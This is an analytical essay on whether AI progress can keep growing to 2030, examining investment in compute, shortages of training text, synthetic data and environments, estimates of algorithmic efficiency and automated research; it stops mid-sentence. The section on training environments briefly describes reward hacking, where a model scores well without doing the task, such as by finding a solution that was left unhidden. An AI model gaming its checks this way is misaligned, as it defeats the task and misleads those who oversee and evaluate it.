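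Until recently the companies could pay for this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies generated $498 billion in cash from operations, 24 per cent more than a year earlier, and invested $497 billion, 93 per cent more, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That left a surplus of about $1 billion, down from $144 billion a year earlier. If investment grew by 70 per cent a year and operating cash by 24 per cent, the companies would need about $430 billion in outside funding in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. Bank of America expects a smaller gap of $163 billion in 2027, on spending of $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Five of the largest companies had already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

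As of July 2026, the same four companies had also committed to nearly $2.4 trillion in future AI spending (The Next Web, *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*). Five companies had signed $1.09 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres (Reuters, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, 2026). These totals overlap, so they can't be added. Google alone reported $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September.

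These promises make a sudden stop less likely. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains that developers and suppliers can borrow against them and build before the technology companies pay anything. Meta, for example, will start paying for a site in Texas in 2028 and for one in Louisiana in 2029. Chips on order and buildings under construction therefore determine most of the supply for 2027 and part of it for 2028.

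The commitments are much weaker evidence of later growth. At the 2026 rate of spending, the $2.4 trillion would last more than three years. If spending grew by 70 per cent a year, it would last only until the middle of 2028. That assumes all of it falls due by then, but some of the leases and energy contracts run for much longer. Continued growth after mid-2028 would require new commitments.

### How long spending can keep growing

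Epoch AI expected total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. It describes the largest companies' spending as growing by a fairly steady 70 per cent a year. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.4 per cent in 2027, assuming the boom in AI demand moderates, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table shows how many years investment would take to reach larger shares of world output, assuming it starts at 1 per cent at the end of 2026 and world growth stays at 3.4 per cent. Inflation would add a few months to most of these figures.

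| Growth in AI investment | Years to 2% | Years to 3% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% a year, the analysts' consensus for 2027 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 70% a year, the recent trend | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 168% a year, enough to quadruple compute | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Nobody knows the largest share of world output that could practically go to AI. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in housing, factories, roads and everything else, so AI spending at 5 per cent of output would be about a fifth of all investment. At the recent rate of growth, spending would reach 5 per cent in early 2030. If the maximum is 3 per cent, the trend would end in early 2029.

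The last row shows what would happen if leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would need the whole industry's investment to grow 2.7-fold a year, because better chips would multiply compute by only 1.49. Investment would pass 5 per cent of world output in less than two years. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up the economy.

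### When compute growth would slow

The analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collects expect spending to level off much sooner. Their consensus is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. Even so, the stock of compute would keep growing, because companies would add new and better chips every year. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and on the assumptions that chip purchases rise in line with total spending, performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year and no chips are retired.

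| Year | Growth of world compute if spending follows the consensus | Growth if spending rises 70% a year after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| 2027 | 2.4× | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 1.9× | 2.6× |
| 2029 | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| 2030 | 1.6× | 2.5× |

In the left-hand column, the stock almost doubles in 2028, but its growth that year is only 60 per cent of the 2025 rate on a logarithmic scale, which most people would call a stall. The consensus for later years deserves limited weight, because the companies' own plans for 2026 rose by at least $80 billion between January and October, and forecasters know less about 2029 than the companies knew about the year ahead.

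The leading developers could put off their own slowdown by continuing to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute, they would need 88 per cent of the world's stock by the end of 2028 on the consensus path. On the faster path, they would need 59 per cent by then and 93 per cent a year later. Google and Meta own about a third of the stock and use much of it themselves, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to slow down between mid-2028 and early 2029.

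Present evidence therefore points to a clear slowdown in the growth of leading developers' compute between mid-2028 and 2030. The slowdown would come earlier only if companies cut back on projects already under way or chip supply fell well short of orders. It would come later only if investment kept growing by at least 70 per cent a year after most of today's commitments had run out, and if there were also further efficiency gains or a larger share of compute went to training. The argument from several inputs covers a period that includes the early end of this range, so its premise that compute has room to grow is fairly safe for 2027 but less so for the second half of 2028.

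The companies building the data centres expect the boom to last longer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and told analysts "We can fund this plan." SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 figure, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. *AI in 2030* also cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output, far above a ceiling of 3 or 5 per cent.

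Epoch AI has become more cautious about the end of the decade. In May 2026 it wrote that compute could not keep growing at its present pace unless the world changed fundamentally soon. But it saw no reason to expect AI progress to stall in 2029, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years and could train new models with the compute they already had.

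## Training data

Computing power should keep growing quickly through 2027, but many observers, including Stanford's AI100 panel in November 2026, think data is already running short. Data is therefore the best available test of what happens to AI progress when one input runs short. Developers have responded by using compute to produce training data and by paying experts to write tasks for models to train on. These replacements work best where a program can check the answer.

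### Why larger models need more text

A language model reads text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about 0.8 of an English word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

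loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Increasing N or D shrinks the term that contains it. But training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

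Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more compute was to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens), and it did better on a wide range of tasks. The best ratio depends on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two filtered collections of web pages.

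If the ratio of text to model size stays fixed, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Epoch AI found that datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Many developers "overtrain" their models, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than the best ratio requires, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

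If developers ran out of text but kept adding compute, they could still enlarge their models, but by this formula the loss could never fall below E + B/D^β. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculate that larger models alone could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress from this source levelled off. At fivefold growth a year, that is a little less than three years of normal scaling.

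### How much text is left

To estimate the stock of public human text, Villalobos and colleagues start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrive at 510 trillion tokens. They then adjust this down because only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough for training, and up because a model can usefully train on good text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

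The stock of text "runs out" when a single training run uses all of it, though the text remains available for later runs. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Their first forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out in 2024. They moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could match books and scientific papers as training data, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm.

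These figures help explain why Narayanan and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that models like GPT-4 had used most of the readily available data. The largest free collection of web pages, Common Crawl, holds about 130 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 13 to 52 trillion are good enough to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and its closest rival were trained on around 13 trillion. Developers may well have used much of the easily collected text by then, but the larger stock still included pages that were harder to collect and repeated use of the best ones.

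Leading developers rarely disclose how much text they use now, but their compute allows a rough estimate. The table shows when the largest training run would need the whole stock of text. It starts from Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025, and assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that half of it goes to pretraining.

| Tokens per parameter | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
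|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | mid-2027 | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 20 | early 2027 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| 100 (heavy overtraining) | early 2026 | mid-2027 | late 2028 |

The central estimate for when training text will run out is still 2028, so the forecast has held up. Text would have run out already only if the stock were small and models were heavily overtrained. The estimated dates would be later if pretraining compute has grown more slowly than total training compute, as 80,000 Hours reports.

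### More from text, and from other media

In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text could make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size, though reaching the upper end would take a very inefficient number of passes. They assume a maximum of five times. The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so repeating text can't extend it further.

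Filtering improves the text but leaves less of it. One study got its best results by keeping the best tenth or so of a raw web crawl, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Villalobos and colleagues expect only modest gains from better selection.

Social media platforms and messaging services each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to competing companies. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

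Images and video are another source. If one image or one second of video counts as 30 tokens, the web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video. Together these are 5.5 times the effective stock of text, but they would last less than two years at the recent growth rate of datasets. Epoch AI thinks other media could multiply the stock tenfold or more, enough to last until 2030. But nobody has shown that a model learns as much about reasoning or programming from a minute of video as from 1,800 tokens of good text. Narayanan and colleagues point out that Google probably wouldn't license YouTube's videos to its competitors.

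### Turning compute into data

Models can write any amount of text. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. But the quality of this text is a problem. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the later models' output became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing human text into the training data reduces the problem.

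Synthetic data works much better when something other than the model can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated geometry problems. If a model attempts a problem a hundred times and a program finds that three attempts are correct, the program has added information the model didn't have about which attempts to imitate.

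Reinforcement learning applies this to language models on a large scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason. From these, the model generated trillions of tokens of practice attempts, on the order of 100,000 for each human-written token.

For work beyond mathematics, developers need environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that build environments for an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. A typical environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and an automatic grader scores the result against a reference solution.

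Good tasks are hard to make. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In a programming task, for example, it might find the solution in a later version of the code that the task's builders forgot to hide. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time at the start, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

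### What developers pay for data

Demand for expert data and environments has grown fast. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. By June, Mercor's annualised revenue was $2 billion. Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and environments, increased its annual revenue from about $20 million to more than $350 million in twelve months, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab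 Training*, which cites Forbes.

Compute still costs far more than training data. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, though part of it pays for serving customers. Mercor and Snorkel's combined annual revenue from all their customers is about 6 per cent of that $40 billion.

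Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2024 that if data became the bottleneck, developers would spend more on data than on compute. Developers still spend far less on data, which suggests that it isn't yet the main constraint. However, low spending could also mean that developers can't find many more good tasks to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but that managing them and checking their work was hard. One founder said that this difficulty was all that kept the company from earning more.

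Task prices also show how closely data now depends on compute. Interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model on each one. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spent entirely on individual tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them, and training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should therefore buy fewer and better tasks. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this advice because it wants to sell developers such tasks.

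### One limit exchanged for others

Generated data has made the shortage of text less important, but it has limits of its own, most clearly its need for compute. Copying a web page takes almost no compute, whereas generating data requires a model to make many attempts, a computer to simulate the environment and often a second model to judge the results. If compute stopped growing, the supply of generated data would soon grow more slowly too.

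The replacements also need tasks with answers that someone can check. Programming and mathematics came first because tests are easy to run and proofs are easy to check, and office work in spreadsheets and customer databases is following. A business strategy or the choice of a research topic is much harder to grade, since the results may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. Developers can ask a model to grade such work against an expert's list of criteria, but the score is only as good as the criteria and the model's judgement.

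This would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who runs this line of products at the data company Scale AI, says there is proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations". A founder Barber and Denain interviewed said training on mathematics transferred less well than training on other tasks. Both sell environments, so they gain if developers believe each new field needs its own. But developers keep buying environments for more kinds of office work, which suggests they don't expect mathematics and programming to be enough.

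Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful data will include some human input for the foreseeable future and will also need automation. As models improve, fewer people can write tasks that are hard enough for them.

### Whether the shortage slowed progress

The scarcity of good new text probably contributed to the slowdown in pretraining and to the reports in late 2024 that progress was stalling. But overall progress, as measured by the time horizon, has sped up since then.

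That evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR's tasks all have results that a program can check, and replacement data is easiest to make for that kind of work. Progress in work that is hard to grade could have slowed without affecting the time horizon. And nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved with unlimited text.

Still, the case is evidence against Hartmann's claim that more compute helps little without new data, because developers used compute to make new data. But they had time to prepare, since text became scarce gradually and researchers had forecast the shortage years ahead. A sudden loss of funding would give them much less warning.

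The substitution has also made the inputs less independent. A stall in compute would now slow the supply of data too, which it would not have done when developers took most of their data from the web. Data is therefore no longer a fully separate source of growth in the argument from several inputs.

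## Algorithms

Better algorithms should be a more independent source of growth than data, because a company can run them on chips it already owns. If growth in compute slows before 2030, they are the most plausible way for capability to keep rising. But estimates of their annual improvement range from less than twofold to sixtyfold, and part of the measured improvement comes from growing compute.

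### Measuring a better algorithm

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by holding performance fixed and asking how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026, a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests roughly how the saving could have arisen.

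| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that uses the chips more fully | 2.5 |

Cheaper hardware isn't algorithmic progress, and using the chips more fully saves time and money without reducing the number of operations. The other two factors, better learning algorithms and better data, together cut training compute by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year. Learning algorithms alone contributed only a factor of 1.26 a year, but most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include better data.

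### Why the estimates disagree

The standard estimate of recent years comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard texts. They then adapted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

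loss = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base date, and a and b are the rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate a + b. In the preferred fit, it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which people usually round to three. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

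Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and broader tests. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k·log(training compute) + b

where k shows how much a model gains from extra compute and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from Meta's LLaMA models, because each generation came in several sizes built to the same recipe. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the answer depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

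A third approach is to find the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this method for its estimate. The method is sensitive to single pairs of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would imply 244-millionfold progress.

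It also measures how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities, which is easier than reaching new ones. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, but developers had to train the larger model first.

Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, which covers all stages of training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ho finds such rates hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year should make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as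 efficient as GPT-2.

### A few innovations account for most of the gain

Extended over about a decade, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from by testing innovations one at a time. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In ablation experiments, they replaced single components, such as the optimizer that adjusts the parameters or the way the model encodes word order, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

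Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time, they saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token, raises the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

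Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's lead widens with scale because its loss falls faster as compute grows. In contrast, removing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 had almost the same effect at every size. The table extends these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

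| Innovation | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction, which also saves more compute at larger scale. The total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many small innovations.

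The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 assumes the trend continues over another five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two main innovations still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

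### When better algorithms need more compute

If one method's loss falls faster with compute than another's, its advantage (the ratio of the compute the two methods need to reach the same loss) grows as a power of the compute used. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, even if nobody improves the transformer. This implies a power of about 0.35, so the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The same transformers would show no algorithmic progress if they were compared with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM.

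Growth in algorithmic efficiency then depends partly on growth in compute. Suppose that compute quadruples and efficiency triples each year, with part of the tripling coming from this effect. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise only about 1.9-fold a year.

Today's gains may depend less on scale. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Ho thinks better data explains such cases more easily than scale does. Beren Millidge goes further in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, arguing that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain.

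*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment from Dwarkesh Podcast, tested this by training small models with every combination of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. But small models may benefit unusually much from careful filtering, and many design changes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The newer collections also came mostly from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which can't go on indefinitely.

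Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* isolates the effect of algorithms by studying an open competition to train a small model to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as possible. With GPT-2 as the baseline, the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year, mostly through modest steps, and the gains did not depend strongly on scale. Some of the tricks probably work only for this competition.

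| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, public designs and data | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Separate innovations, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by 231 models | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A judgement covering all training | 10× |
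| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an existing capability | 60× |

The estimates are higher in comparisons of commercial models than in controlled experiments on small ones. Scale, private data, post-training and statistical error could all contribute to the difference, and nobody has separated their effects. The lower figures are the safer guide to how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing, and even a 1.6-fold gain per year doubles efficiency every 18 months.

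### Steady refinement and rare changes of method

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described algorithmic progress as a steady flow of ideas, most of them small and a few worth a factor of ten. In 2025 he guessed that together they amount to roughly a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes objects that this rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, come to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year.

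Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems in connecting them cut the share of their capacity in use from 60 to 40 per cent. Engineers who restore it to 60 per cent have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who assumed the new chips would run at the usual 60 per cent has already counted that gain. The disagreement is hard to settle because Byrnes has never trained a language model and Amodei has seen private results.

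Researchers have been refining existing algorithms for long enough that the trend can be extrapolated two years ahead with some confidence. Changes of method are much harder to forecast. Transformers appeared in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If such changes arrive at random about once every seven years, the chance of another in the next two years is about 25 per cent. If the 2022 correction counts as a third change and the rate is one every three and a half years, the chance rises to 44 per cent. Both estimates are rough, because two or three events are far too few to establish a rate and the field now has many more researchers than in 2017.

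Even if no new method arrives, AI progress need not level off by 2028, because developers can keep exploiting an old one for years. The transformer's largest measured savings in compute came long after its invention. Reasoning training has had a similar effect over a shorter time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that Epoch's index of benchmark results rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Developers turned to reasoning training at roughly that time.

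### Experiment compute

Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method that seems mediocre in a small test may also be the best one for a large run, and a laboratory that runs only small tests would discard it. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

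If experiment compute keeps tripling each year while the largest training runs grow fivefold, the number of full-scale tests a company can run will keep falling, by 40 per cent a year. Laboratories can instead test a method at several small sizes and extend the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but Paino's remark suggests that such forecasts often fail.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a partial way round this limit. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. This helps most with refinements that work at any size. A stall in compute would do more to delay the discovery of methods that need models larger than any that exist. Even then, researchers would have time to try ideas at the present scale that they had skipped while rushing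 to build larger models.

### Longer reasoning and tools

Some gains come from how people use a model after training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on a set of difficult science questions. Yet o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than GPT-4o. The central estimate for Anthropic's models was similar, at about ten times. Roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the new training and half from letting the model think longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

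Developers can repeat the gain from longer thinking, but every answer then costs more. Extended reasoning multiplied the text that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced by 10 to 20, and a second increase of that size would make answers 100 to 400 times as long as the original ones. Falling costs would offset some of this increase. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given quality about threefold a year, based on a comparison of open models that removes the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, the savings would offset a 15-fold increase in thinking after about two and a half years. Byrnes attributes most of the savings to distillation, which depends on better large models continuing to appear.

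Developers can also improve a model by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements of this sort, including better prompts and software for planning a task, often raised performance on particular tasks as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. Developers add a given tool only once, though models can learn to use it better. Each improvement may be a one-time gain, so continued growth from this source depends on finding new ones.

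### How much room is left

Hartmann's example of sorting, where progress nearly stopped after a few years, is a poor guide to algorithms in general. Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of steps for sorting by comparing pairs of items, and good methods are already close to it. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training a language model. A survey cited by Forethought tracked many families of algorithms, applied to very large problems, over several decades. Close to half hardly improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

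*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares AI with the human brain to estimate roughly how much algorithms can still improve. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and assumes that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹. If the two use each operation equally well, matching the brain would bring a 100,000-fold gain.

They then argued that the brain itself is far from the limit, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. They therefore added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

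Several of these steps are doubtful. A lifetime of learning leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, so the comparison may overstate how efficiently the brain learns. The figure for GPT-6 was a guess made before its release. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would shrink the first gap from five orders of magnitude to 3.4. The largest part of the estimate, the 4 to 12 orders beyond the brain, rests mostly on judgement.

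Even so, a physical ceiling is unlikely to matter by 2028. If the room for improvement is nine orders of magnitude, the low end of the estimate, tenfold gains each year would take nine years to exhaust it, and threefold gains would take 19. Davidson and colleagues warn that progress could slow much earlier as improvements become harder to find. It is also unclear whether the field is moving towards the brain's efficiency at all. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) questions whether models have become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and suggests that developers have mostly given them broader and better data.

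## Researchers, human and automated

Better algorithms come from research, and the leading AI companies have been adding researchers much faster than the field as a whole has grown. They can't keep hiring at that pace for long. AI systems now do part of the work, and in November 2026 METR concluded that they were probably the main reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. How much automation can speed up progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much computing power automated research needs.

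### Why human numbers can't keep tripling

OpenAI's tenfold growth between 2021 and early 2025 was a little less than a doubling each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research staff at AI companies have recently grown faster, roughly threefold a year. The wider field has grown far more slowly. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or 9 per cent growth a year. Publications are a crude measure of the number of researchers, partly because companies keep much of their work secret, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

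The leading companies have probably grown mostly by taking a larger share of the available people, much as they have with chips. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have 9,000 after two years and 243,000 after five. Companies can hire from one another, but that doesn't increase the total number of researchers. They can also recruit mathematicians, physicists and programmers, who need time to learn the field. A doctorate takes about five years, so nearly everyone who will finish one in machine learning by the end of 2028 has already started.

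A stall in hiring would have slowed progress only slightly by then, because growth in compute would sustain most of the progress. The slowdown would worsen later, because each discovery tends to take more work than the one before.

### Diminishing returns, and when automation can overcome them

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, wrote the growth rate of a technology as a product:

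growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. Progress stayed steady only because the workforce grew. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

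Automated researchers complicate this pattern because their number depends on their own results. If they double the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Forethought weighs this feedback against diminishing returns. The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Figures from Bloom and colleagues show how widely r can vary. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, their figures imply an r of about a third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the returns to chip research were still high enough that a self-expanding workforce would have grown faster over time.

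To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as many researchers are there to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

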